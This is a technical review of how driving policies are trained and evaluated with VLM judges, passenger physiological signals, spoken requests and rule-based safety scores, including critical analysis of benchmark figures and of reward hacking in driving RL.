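The DriveCritic dataset contains 5,730 pairs of trajectories from scenes where the rules are likely to be misleading. Each pair consists of the human drive and an alternative from a fixed set. In 3,289 pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the remaining 2,441, the alternative makes more progress than the human drive, and both have perfect scores on every other rule.

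One expert, the paper's main author, labelled all 1,166 test pairs and wrote a guideline while doing so. For the training pairs, Song and colleagues labelled the human drive as better in every lane-keeping pair, and GPT-5 labelled the progress pairs, following instructions based on that guideline. On the 503 progress pairs in the test set, which were the harder ones, GPT-5 agreed with the expert 82% of the time. If GPT-5 was wrong as often in training as in the test set, and so was the choice of the human drive, about 12% of all the training labels contradict the expert's judgment.

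Song and colleagues then trained a much smaller VLM with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on explanations that GPT-5 had written for 1,100 pairs after being given the labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the labels. The table shows how often different judges agreed with the expert on the whole test set. The last row is calculated from the published label counts.

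| Judge | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41% |
| GPT-5 without the guideline | 55% |
| Image classifier trained on the same pairs | 65% |
| DriveCritic's trained VLM | 76% |
| Always choosing the human drive | 78% |

EPDMS did worse than chance partly because the researchers selected scenes where it tends to fail. The last row is more of a problem for DriveCritic. The expert preferred the human drive in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing the human drive would match the expert more often than the trained judge did. The judge wasn't told which trajectory was human, but in more than half of its training pairs the label always favoured the human one. It may have learned to recognise human-looking paths to some extent, which would be of little use for comparing two plans from the same policy.

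### What agreement with one expert proves

Whether 76% agreement is good depends on how often two experts would agree with each other. If they agree on 78% of these pairs, the judge is almost as good as an expert, but if they agree on 95%, it is much worse. *The Reasonable Crowd* could make this comparison because it had about 24 answers per pair. Song and colleagues had only one, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between raters.

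GPT-5's 82% is also probably a little optimistic, because the expert refined the guideline while labelling the test pairs, and GPT-5's instructions came from that guideline. The figure measures how well GPT-5 applies one person's rules to the examples that helped to shape them. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) reports a cleaner test of a judge that grades written reasoning about driving. The researchers fixed the judge and its prompt before looking at the human labels. On 200 outputs, each again labelled by only one person, the judge came within one point of the human score, on a scale from 0 to 8, 88.5% of the time.

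A developer can also test a judge without human labels by swapping the order of the two trajectories and checking whether its choice changes. DriveCritic's judge changed its choice in 18% of the test pairs. Since its accuracy was 76.0% in one order and 76.5% in the other, this means it was right both times on about 67% of the pairs and wrong both times on about 15%. Keeping only the consistent answers would leave 82% of the pairs, and the judge would be right on about 82% of those. This requires one more query per pair.

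### Letting the VLM choose the rules

DriveCritic's judge has to work out from images both what happened and whether it was appropriate. DriveJudge splits the work. The VLM decides which rules make sense in a scene, and ordinary code then measures how well the car followed them. Sun, Xie and colleagues show the VLM four frames, each with a camera view, a top-down map and the trajectory. For each of seven rules, the VLM answers "Useful" or "Questionable". In simplified form, the score is

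$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m\, w_m\, s_m}{\sum_m g_m\, w_m}$$

where $s_m$ is the result for rule $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the VLM keeps the rule and 0 if it drops it. Suppose a car moves out of its lane to pass a parked van. It scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 for progress, comfort and time to collision. With equal weights, the total is 0.75. If the VLM drops lane keeping for this scene, the total is 1. In the full version, collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction multiply the score, so a complete failure on one of them reduces it to 0 unless the VLM drops that rule.

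Human annotators labelled only whether each drive was reasonable, so the researchers had to infer which rules to drop. If people called a drive reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, the VLM was trained to ignore that rule in that scene. This included the collision rule, even though the prompt describes it as always critical when other road users or obstacles are visible. Ignoring the collision rule is justified if it raised a false alarm, but not if the annotator mislabelled the drive. A cautious developer could prevent the VLM from ever switching off the collision rule.

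Sun, Xie and colleagues tested DriveJudge on 1,083 human-labelled windows, of which 23.3% were failures. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable drive higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 57% |
| EPDMS | 58% |
| Small VLM trained to give a score directly | 69% |
| The same VLM choosing rules | 78% |
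| Larger VLM choosing rules | 79% |

The rules added 9 percentage points for the same small VLM, so measuring the driving in code helped. Simple accuracy figures can be misleading. GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of the windows correctly at one threshold, but a judge that called every drive reasonable would get the same accuracy.

DriveJudge also seems to beat DriveCritic at choosing between trajectories, by 83% to 76%. But Sun, Xie and colleagues first removed 304 of the 1,166 DriveCritic test pairs as ambiguous, even though Song and colleagues had already discarded the pairs they found unclear. In a typical removed pair, the car crept forward in one plan and stood still in the other.

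Judging by the published numbers, this filter seems to have removed only pairs whose labels favoured the human drive. The original set had 912 such pairs and 254 that favoured the alternative. ADE always favours the human drive, because it measures distance from that drive, and it matched the labels on 70.53% of the remaining 862 pairs, or 608. That leaves 254 pairs that favoured the alternative, as many as in the original set, so all 304 removed pairs must have favoured the human drive. There were also exactly 304 progress pairs in which the expert had preferred the slower human drive.

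If the filter removed that whole group, the faster plan is the right answer in every remaining progress pair. This would favour DriveJudge, because the two plans in each pair differ only on the progress rule, so the slower one can't score higher as long as the VLM keeps the same rules for both. The filtered test may therefore leave out the cases where a judge has to recognise justified caution, so DriveJudge's lead over DriveCritic is weak evidence that it judges better. DriveJudge's result on the 1,083 windows is more convincing.

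DriveJudge scored eight existing policies between 0.88 and 0.92, while EPDMS scored them between 0.82 and 0.87. Sun, Xie and colleagues suggest that EPDMS's rules undervalue these policies. Some of the increase is automatic, though, because dropping a rule on which a plan scores below its own average raises the total. The policies' ranking hardly changed. Nobody has yet reported using DriveJudge as a training reward or testing it in closed loop.

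### Errors that repeat across the labels

Two judges that each mislabel 10% of pairs can have very different effects on a policy. If the errors are random, nine in ten labels are still correct in every kind of scene, and collecting ten times as many labels from the same VLM reduces the effect of the errors. If the errors all involve distant cyclists, the policy learns the wrong behaviour around distant cyclists, and the extra labels reinforce it.

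*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that even an object's presence quickly became harder to detect in small VLMs' internal signals as the object moved further away. A car at 50 km/h needs to react to objects well ahead of it, so a judge with this weakness could repeatedly choose plans that brake too late.

A VLM can also produce a sensible answer without using the images. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty et al., 2026) found that VLMs often based plausible driving decisions on associations with the words in the question. Some gave the same answers when the weather in the image changed, and some gave confident driving advice with no image at all. A well-written explanation is therefore poor evidence that the label is right.

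*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose VLMs with up to 8 billion parameters on checking trajectories for collisions or leaving the road, and they were at most 64% accurate. Chen and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model for the task, which reached 81% on both checks. It also reached 98% on legality, which covers red lights and solid lines. But the legality labels came from another VLM, Qwen3.5, so the 98% measures agreement with Qwen3.5, even where Qwen3.5 misreads a traffic light.

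Chen and colleagues also tested their learned reward in closed loop, which neither VL-DPO nor DriveJudge did. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised a policy's driving score in the CARLA simulator from 40.2 to 51.4 out of 100. A rule-based reward raised it to 55.0, and adding the learned scores for legality and route-following to the rules raised it to 57.1. An imperfect machine judge can therefore improve a policy, and it was most useful here for things the rules didn't measure. The comfort score fell by more than half with all three rewards.

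Using another VLM to check the labels helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they compare written answers. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges made from five small open models, each prompted in two different ways, the correlation was 0.21, which gives 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Neither study involved driving, but VLMs that share training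 data and methods could easily share blind spots on the road.

A model used as a judge may also favour related models. In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Lima and New York and 10 VLMs about dashcam clips, and had a Qwen model rate how well the answers agreed. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement between people and VLMs was 0.22. Excluding the two VLMs related to the judge lowered it to zero. People in the two cities gave similar answers, while the VLMs' answers differed from theirs. The researchers chose clips on which VLMs disagreed most, so the gap between people and VLMs is probably smaller in ordinary traffic.

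Human labels are still the best way to find these errors, and checking a judge takes far fewer labels than training does. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for estimating a judge's accuracy and finding mistakes that several judges share. For driving, a random sample would be inefficient. If distant cyclists appear in 1% of scenes, 500 random checks would include about five such scenes. A developer would learn more by choosing 50 scenes for each suspected weakness and having at least two people label each scene.

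### Labelling outside the car

VL-DPO uses the VLM only to prepare training data, and the finished policy drives without it. If the VLM took 30 seconds to reason through a scene, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover more than 400 metres before the answer arrived, which would be too late to use. Offline, the same VLM could label all 2,037 training scenes in about 17 hours, or much faster with several running at once.

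Xu, Jerfel and colleagues also tried a method that needs the VLM during driving. The VLM named a manoeuvre, such as "left lane change", which the policy received as an extra input. This gave an ADE of 2.72 metres, better than the 2.88 with VLM pairs, but a slightly lower RFS of 8.06 in the main comparison. The small gain in ADE would probably not justify the delay of running a large model for every plan.

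Offline labelling also gives developers time to ask the VLM twice, discard inconsistent answers and send doubtful cases to a person. They can repeat the labelling when the policy changes or a better VLM comes out, which would be expensive with human raters. But replacing the VLM doesn't correct a policy already trained on its wrong labels. Developers still have to find those labels and retrain the policy.

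## Using passengers' bodily reactions and spoken requests

Passengers can provide information that a VLM judging a trajectory from pictures lacks, because they feel how hard the car brakes and know things no camera records, such as whether they are late for a train. Researchers have tried to use this information by measuring passengers' bodily reactions and by letting them say what they want.

### A faster pulse as a preference

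Sun and colleagues, who gave the frame-by-frame explanation for why RLHF is rare, proposed inferring preferences from sensor data instead. In their simulator, people drive cars or act as pedestrians around an automated car. A wristband records heart rate once a second and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, four times a second. Another sensor tracks gaze 125 times a second, and the simulator logs steering and pedal use about 60 times a second.

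A language model then turns these readings into preferences. It records a negative preference for a manoeuvre during which a passenger's heart rate jumps, and a positive one for smooth, confident handling. These preferences are used to fine-tune an already trained policy with an ordinary RLHF objective.

The 2024 paper describes only this set-up and some first demonstrations, in which GPT-4o imitates a human driver and advises people in the simulator. The team doesn't seem to have published a trained driving policy since.

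The paper also doesn't explain what the language model should compare a disliked manoeuvre with, although a preference requires two options and a faster pulse is a reaction to only one. Because the participants may be driving cars themselves, a faster pulse could also be a reaction to their own driving.

### Heart rate can fall when people are uncomfortable

Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, tested several bodily signals on 40 people in a driving simulator. The automated car drove at 100 km/h and approached a truck travelling ahead of it at 80 km/h. The car began to brake only 9 metres from the truck and came as close as 4.2 metres. Participants couldn't intervene, but they held a lever and pressed it harder the more uncomfortable they felt.

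Heart rate fell significantly during discomfort, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Skin conductance showed no effect. People's pupils widened, and they blinked less and pushed themselves back in their seats. Under the rule Sun and colleagues suggest, the language model would have missed the discomfort or even recorded a preference for tailgating.

Heart rate doesn't track risk consistently within a single ride either. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), people in a high-risk condition had a heart rate of 88–91 beats per minute at one stage, compared with 84–86 in a low-risk condition. On a straight, busy stretch of road, the high-risk group had the lower heart rate. The paper suggests that this group had got used to the car after a period without errors.

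Bodily signals can also reflect what passengers believe about the car. *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events* (Palatinus, Lukovics and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 41 people rode round a closed test track, once with a professional driver and once in self-driving mode. On both laps the car swerved around a dummy deer and a dummy child. Brain activity suggested a moderate preference for the human driver. But the self-driving mode replayed a human driver's recorded movements, so passengers may have reacted more to knowing that nobody was steering than to the driving itself.

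Physiological signals also differ from person to person. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) recorded wristband data from four men supervising a partly automated car on public highways. They trained networks to classify each man's awareness into one of four levels. Networks trained on one man's data were 93% accurate on average, while those trained on several men's data were 54% accurate.

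The 93% is probably too high. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows that started 3 seconds apart, then randomly assigned the windows to training or testing. Neighbouring windows share 27 of their 30 seconds, so most of the test data was also in the training data. If the difference between people is real, though, a robotaxi company would need labelled data from each passenger before it could interpret their pulse.

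### Brain signals as a reward

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) went further than Sun and colleagues by using bodily signals to train a driving policy. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG typically shows a peak called the P3 about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event.

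The researchers recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, after excluding those who got motion sickness or weren't engaged enough in the task. Participants wore a VR headset and followed a car that braked without warning 4 to 7 seconds after the previous event. A small network learned to predict from images of the scene whether a participant's brain response would be strong or weak. It was right 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This accuracy doesn't measure how well the brain response identifies bad driving.

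Because the network needs only images, nobody has to wear electrodes while the policy trains. At each step the reward was

$$r_t = -\hat p(s_t) - 100\,C_t + e_t$$

where $\hat p(s_t)$ is the predicted probability of a strong response to scene $s_t$, $C_t$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and $e_t$ covers smaller terms for standing still and for following distance. Suppose the prediction is 0.9 when the car is too close to a braking vehicle and 0.2 when it keeps a good gap. Being too close then costs an extra 0.7 per step, so 143 such steps cost as much as one crash. The policy gets a warning before it hits anything, whereas a collision penalty arrives only afterwards.

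The table shows driving scores out of 100 in the CARLA simulator, averaged over five training runs. For the clip comparisons, three people made 2,000 choices between 2-second clips, which took about 10 hours.

| Training | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reward | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitation of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reinforcement learning, clip comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
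| Reinforcement learning, predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-based reward did best in both tasks, but the spreads are wide. If they are standard deviations across the five runs, the 13-point lead over clip comparisons in emergency braking has a standard error of about 22 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 63-point lead over the ordinary reward has a standard error of about 16 points, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

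It's less clear that the improvement required brains. The predicted response may mostly indicate that the car in front is braking or getting close, and none of the comparisons replaced it with a simple penalty for a short time to collision. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, did run a test of this kind. They recorded the pulse of four people steering a simulated car through a maze, and trained a network to predict from images when blood would withdraw from the fingers, a sign of stress. Their reward mixed a task reward $r$ with the predicted response $\tilde r$:

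$$\hat r = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde r$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the car learned faster and went longer without a collision than with the task reward alone. It also did better than with a reward based on distance to the nearest wall, so the pulse seems to have provided information beyond that distance. When the pulse reward had too much weight, however, the car hardly moved, because standing still caused the least stress.

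Both studies tested drivers rather than passengers. In Zhuang and colleagues' control sessions, where software braked and participants only steered, the brain response was much weaker. Passengers do even less, so their response may be weaker still.

### Turning a request into reward weights

A passenger can tell the car things that a pulse reading can't show, such as being late for work. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that receives a written instruction along with the camera image and route. The instructions cover aggressive, neutral and conservative driving styles in 20 traffic scenarios, and range from direct commands to hints such as "I'm tired".

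The policy learns what the instructions mean through its reward, which has terms for safety, speed and comfort:

$$R = w_s\,[\text{TTC} \ge \beta] + w_e\,e^{-\alpha\,|v - v_{\text{pref}}|} + w_c\,[\text{smooth}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. TTC is the time to collision, $v$ is the car's speed, and "smooth" means steering and acceleration stay within set limits. For each scenario and instruction, GPT-5 proposes the weights, the preferred speed $v_{\text{pref}}$, the safety threshold $\beta$ and the comfort limits, and human experts then review them.

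Suppose the car is catching up with a slower vehicle. It can keep going at 12 m/s, with a time to collision of 3 seconds, or slow to 9 m/s, which raises the time to collision to 5 seconds. Both plans are smooth, and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

| Instruction | $w_s$, $w_e$, $w_c$ | $\beta$ | $v_{\text{pref}}$ | Reward at 12 m/s | Reward at 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take it easy" | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 4 s | 9 m/s | 0.41 | 1.00 |
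| "I'm running late" | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.5 s | 12 m/s | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The request reverses the ranking, partly because it lowers the safety threshold, so that a 3-second margin fails the first threshold but passes the second. Passengers who say they are late may not realise that they are also asking for smaller safety margins.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on Bench2Drive, and ended each route at the first collision.

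| Instruction | Routes completed successfully | Mean speed | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67% | 7.7 m/s | 27 s |
| Neutral | 71% | 6.3 m/s | 41 s |
| Conservative | 72% | 6.2 m/s | 47 s |

The car clearly responded to the instruction, and the aggressive style's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower than the conservative style's. Yet the aggressive style was hardly faster than the original model, which averaged 7.7 m/s and 25 seconds when given the same instructions. The styles differed mainly because the new policy slowed down for the other two. A version with fixed weights succeeded on about 71% of routes whatever the instruction, but its speed barely changed.

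The policy can also adapt to a person's long-term habits. Thirty people drove the 20 scenarios in a simulator and filled in a questionnaire, and the policy learned to drive differently for different profiles. The paper gives results for four drivers. Software matched 11 of 12 test drives to the right group of drivers for the two whose data the policy had trained on, and 10 of 12 for the two who were new to it. Ten evaluators rated the similarity between the policy's driving and each person's own at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

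These scores measure how closely the car's driving resembles a person's own, but the students Basu, Yang and colleagues tested preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. No one in the *Drive My Way* study reported, as a passenger, whether they liked the ride.

### Turning a request into a manoeuvre

A language model can also interpret the request during the trip, while a faster system decides whether to act on it. In *Towards Human-Centric Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini receives the passenger's words, a text description of nearby traffic and records of similar past situations, then reasons through them and outputs a preferred lane. A small policy, trained by reinforcement learning to head for whatever lane it is given, then chooses whether to slow down, cruise, speed up, or move left or right. A final check blocks actions that look dangerous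 given the distances, speeds and free space around the car.

In one simulated drive, the passenger says they are in a hurry and want to go faster. After 1 second, the language model generates a request to move into the oncoming lane, which is clear, and the car starts to overtake. At 20 seconds, the model generates a request to move back. A faster vehicle is approaching from behind, so the policy first speeds up to widen the gap and changes lanes at 23 seconds. The passenger and the language model can only request a manoeuvre, not force it. In Wang and colleagues' work, by contrast, experts set their limits before training, and the paper describes no separate check that could refuse a request on the road.

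On the two-way road, the system averaged 6.8 m/s with a minimum time to collision of 4.5 seconds. The most cautious of the three comparison methods averaged 5.1 m/s with a minimum of 10.4 seconds, and the other two drove faster but with minimums below 3 seconds. The system was the slowest of the four when merging. None of the reported measures isolates how often the car did what the passenger asked. A lane also can't represent a request such as "brake more gently".

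A little evidence suggests that spoken requests help supervised cars. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Talk2Drive, which used GPT-4 to interpret commands and reduced takeovers at simplified junctions and in car parks with little traffic.

### Delays, other causes and unnoticed dangers

The delays below are rough, and those for heart rate, skin conductance and the eyes come from general physiology, not from driving studies.

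| Signal | What it can detect | Delay | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Stress or discomfort, in either direction | Several seconds | Conversation, getting used to the car |
| Skin conductance | Arousal, including fear | A few seconds | Heat, motion sickness |
| Pupils and blinking | Attention, surprise | About a second | Changes in light |
| EEG | Surprise, mental effort | 0.3–0.7 seconds | Any unexpected sight |
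| Spoken request | Haste, fear, a wish for comfort | Several seconds | Vague or exaggerated wording |

Delayed reactions are a problem for training mainly because they make it hard to identify the cause. A policy that replans ten times a second makes 50 plans in 5 seconds, and a late rise in heart rate doesn't show which plan caused it. EEG is much faster. Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, detected emergency braking about 600 milliseconds before drivers pressed the pedal, with 91% accuracy. But their ten participants were about to act, and passengers aren't. *Hybrid Systems to Boost EEG-Based Real-Time Action Decoding in Car Driving Scenarios* cites a lower performance of 0.70 for detecting that a directional cue was wrong, in a laboratory and a real car.

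Studies disagree on whether skin conductance indicates passenger comfort. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* cites a study that found it to be the best indicator, while Beggiato and colleagues found no effect. The paper also cites work linking skin conductance to motion sickness, so a passenger who feels sick from reading could produce a similar signal to one who is frightened by the driving.

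None of these signals can reveal a danger that the passenger hasn't noticed. Participants in Beggiato and colleagues' simulator had nothing to do but watch the road, and even they didn't press the lever in 32 of the 240 close approaches. Zhuang and colleagues discarded trials in which the driver wasn't looking at the car ahead. Many robotaxi passengers will be looking at their phones. If the car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist they don't see, their pulse will stay calm, and a system that treats a calm pulse as approval will reinforce the pass.

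The opposite error may be worse, because a reward for calm passengers, like a reward model that penalises hard braking, could teach the policy not to brake hard for a child who runs into the road. A developer could avoid both errors by treating calm as missing data and a strong reaction as a reason to review the recording, and by using neither directly as a reward.

Asking passengers about discomfort may be simpler than inferring it from their bodily reactions. Beggiato and colleagues needed the lever to find out when people were uncomfortable, and judged every other signal against it. A button in the car would give developers the same information from any passenger willing to press it.

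## Combining human feedback with safety rules and testing

Ratings, comparisons, takeovers and passengers' reactions can all improve a driving policy, but none should be the only protection against collisions. A model trained on this feedback will sometimes be wrong about what people would think of a new plan. The random forest in *The Reasonable Crowd*, for example, mispredicted 7% of the pairs on which people agreed most.

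Optimisation makes these errors dangerous even when they are rare. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is dangerous but the reward model scores it above every safe plan. A developer who checks plans at random will rarely find one. But if the car samples 64 plans and follows the one with the highest score, the chance that it follows a dangerous plan is $1 - 0.999^{64}$, or about 6%. With 1,024 samples, it is about 64%. Training against the reward model has a similar effect, because it makes overrated plans more probable.

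*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward as hackable if optimising it can make true performance worse. Most practical rewards are hackable to some degree, including scores that people gave directly. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways to exploit Waymo's RFS as a training reward. The formula checks a plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path between those times can drift, and it uses only the rated trajectory that gives the plan the highest score. The paper's training reward instead checks every second and combines the rated trajectories with fixed weights based on their human scores.

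### Multiplying the safety checks

One way to limit the damage is to keep safety out of the average. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define the NAVSIM benchmark's EPDMS as

$$\text{EPDMS} = \prod_{m \in \text{safety}} s_m \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} w_m}$$

where each $s_m$ is the result of one check, between 0 and 1.

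| Check | Possible results | Role |
|---|---|---|
| No collision that is the car's fault | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplied |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 | Multiplied |
| Driving in the right direction | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplied |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0 or 1 | Multiplied |
| Progress along the route | 0 to 1 | Averaged, weight 5 |
| Sufficient time to collision | 0 or 1 | Averaged, weight 5 |
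| Lane keeping | 0 or 1 | Averaged, weight 2 |
| Comfort, given the car's recent motion | 0 or 1 | Averaged, weight 2 |
| Comfort across successive plans | 0 or 1 | Averaged, weight 2 |

The older PDMS multiplies only the first two checks, and averages progress, time to collision and comfort with weights of 5, 5 and 2.

A developer can use the same structure with a learned preference as the quality term. Suppose a reward model gives 0.95 to a brisk, smooth plan that hits a cyclist, and 0.80 to a hesitant plan that doesn't. Multiplying by the collision check gives the first plan 0 and the second 0.80. In a weighted sum with 10% of the weight on the collision check, the first scores $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ and the second $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.82$, so the plan that hits the cyclist ranks higher. The collision check would need more than 13% of the weight to reverse this order, and a larger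 gap in quality would require more. Averaging suits the quality terms because, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out, it allows compromises between qualities such as comfort and progress.

Multiplication also has weaknesses. In NAVSIM, hitting a static object only halves the score, so the brisk plan would still score 0.475 if it hit a bollard instead of a cyclist. A score of 0 also doesn't show how close a plan came to being safe. If every sampled plan in a scene collides, GRPO gets no training signal from that scene, even if one plan braked almost in time. Yang and colleagues describe a method, ELF-VLA, that handles these all-zero scenes by diagnosing whether the planning, the reasoning or the execution failed.

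### Filtering plans before people judge them

Software can simulate a policy's candidate plans, discard those that lead to collisions and show people the rest. Raters can then focus on trade-offs that a rule can't settle. Gen-Drive did roughly this, but with a VLM in place of the people.

If a filter removes colliding plans before training, the reward model has no examples of collisions, so its scores for such plans are unreliable. The developer then has to run the same filter wherever the reward model is used, or put the discarded plans back into the training data, labeled as worse than any plan that passed.

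A filter for softer rules, such as lane keeping, would probably do more harm than good. It would reject a plan that crosses a lane marking to give a cyclist more room, yet human judgement is most useful for plans like this.

### Preference labels from safety scores

Rules can also supply the preferences. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, train a policy that chooses from a menu of 8,192 trajectories. Nobody compares any of them. In the first stage, the policy learns to match a target probability for each trajectory $\tau$:

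$$p(\tau) \;\propto\; \text{Sim}(\tau)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(\tau)$$

$\text{Sim}$ measures how close a trajectory is to the one the human drove. Suppose one trajectory has a similarity of 0.04 but a PDMS of 0.2 because it passes too close to a parked car, and another has a similarity of 0.01 and a PDMS of 0.9. The second gets about four times the probability of the first, although it is much less like the human's path.

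The second stage uses DPO. The policy samples 1,024 trajectories, and the one with the best combined score becomes the preferred option. The rejected option is the trajectory closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so the policy learns to avoid plans that look human but are unsafe. This raised the PDMS to 90.0, compared with 89.3 when the lowest-scoring trajectory was rejected instead.

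Such plans are a problem for imitation. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* compared one policy's plans with human driving in closed-loop simulation. The median distance from the human path was 1.2 metres for plans from runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres for plans from completed runs.

The table shows what each part of DriveDPO's training contributes on NAVSIM. All figures are out of 100.

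| Training signal | No collision | Stays on the road | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human path only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Removing the safety rules raised the share of plans that left the road from 2.7% to 8.8%. Removing the human path made collisions more common, which Shang and colleagues attribute to aggressive and unreasonable driving. Human driving therefore adds safety information that the rules lack, even though the rules check for collisions directly.

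The policy trained only on rules also has a higher PDMS than the one trained only on human driving, even though it does worse on collisions. Because PDMS multiplies by the collision score, a single plan cannot make up for a collision with speed or comfort. But the benchmark averages over thousands of scenes, so a policy can collide in a few more of them and still score higher overall by staying on the road in others.

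In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, DriveDPO completed 30.6% of routes successfully and had a driving score of 62.0, compared with 30.0% and 59.9 for an older method called TCP. Its comfort score was 26.8, while two other policies scored 43.6 and 46.0. Shang and colleagues don't report closed-loop results without the safety rules or without DPO, so it's unclear whether the benefits of either on NAVSIM carry over to closed-loop driving.

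Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, avoid pairs altogether. Their policy, EMPlan, proposes 256 trajectories, and software scores the quarter that are closest to the human path. High scorers get the label "desirable" and low scorers "undesirable", while those in between serve as a reference. For a desirable trajectory, the loss is

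$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big), \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi(\tau \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid o)}$$

where $z_0$ is the average $r$ of the reference trajectories. For an undesirable one, $r$ and $z_0$ swap places. If training doubles the probability of a desirable trajectory and leaves the reference group unchanged, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.33 when $\beta = 1$. Every labelled trajectory contributes individually, whereas DriveDPO uses two of its 1,024 samples.

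This fine-tuning raised EMPlan's PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. The policy also trained directly on the reward scores, and Chen, Wang and colleagues didn't test either kind of training alone, so the unpaired labels may account for only some of the gain. They tested EMPlan only on NAVSIM with traffic that doesn't react, and didn't try it without the safety rules.

### Rules as the whole reward

A rule-based driving score can also replace the preferences completely. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) uses two stages of training. The first samples groups of plans, as in GRPO, and uses PDMS as the entire planning reward. The second rewards a plan for ending close to the recorded endpoint, but gives it 0 if it fails the collision or road check. Without those checks, a plan could drive through a parked car and still get the full reward for ending in the right place. However, the collision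 check only requires a score above 0, so a plan that hits a static object, which scores ½, would apparently still pass.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* tests driving policies before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS itself as the reward, while Qwen-Drive combined a similar score with closeness to the human path. Each policy drove in 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half-second, and the researchers ran the test with two ways of moving the car. In one, a simulated controller steered a model of the vehicle along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at each planned position. The table gives the closed-loop PDMS on a scale from 0 to 1.

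| Policy | Controller: before | Controller: after | Playback: before | Playback: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| NoRD | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Reinforcement learning improved all four policies with the controller but made three of them much worse with playback. The number of times Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

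An earlier set of playback runs suggests how this happened. After reinforcement learning, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down. But half a second later, before the car had slowed much, the next plan often set a higher speed than the previous one had. Each plan could therefore look cautious by itself while the car kept going too fast. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven revisions raised the planned speed, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning.

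Playback isn't more realistic than a controller, since a real car can't jump to its planned position. Still, if a policy's improvement depends on the simulated controller, it may not carry over to a car with a different controller. A developer would have to repeat the closed-loop test with a model of the actual vehicle.

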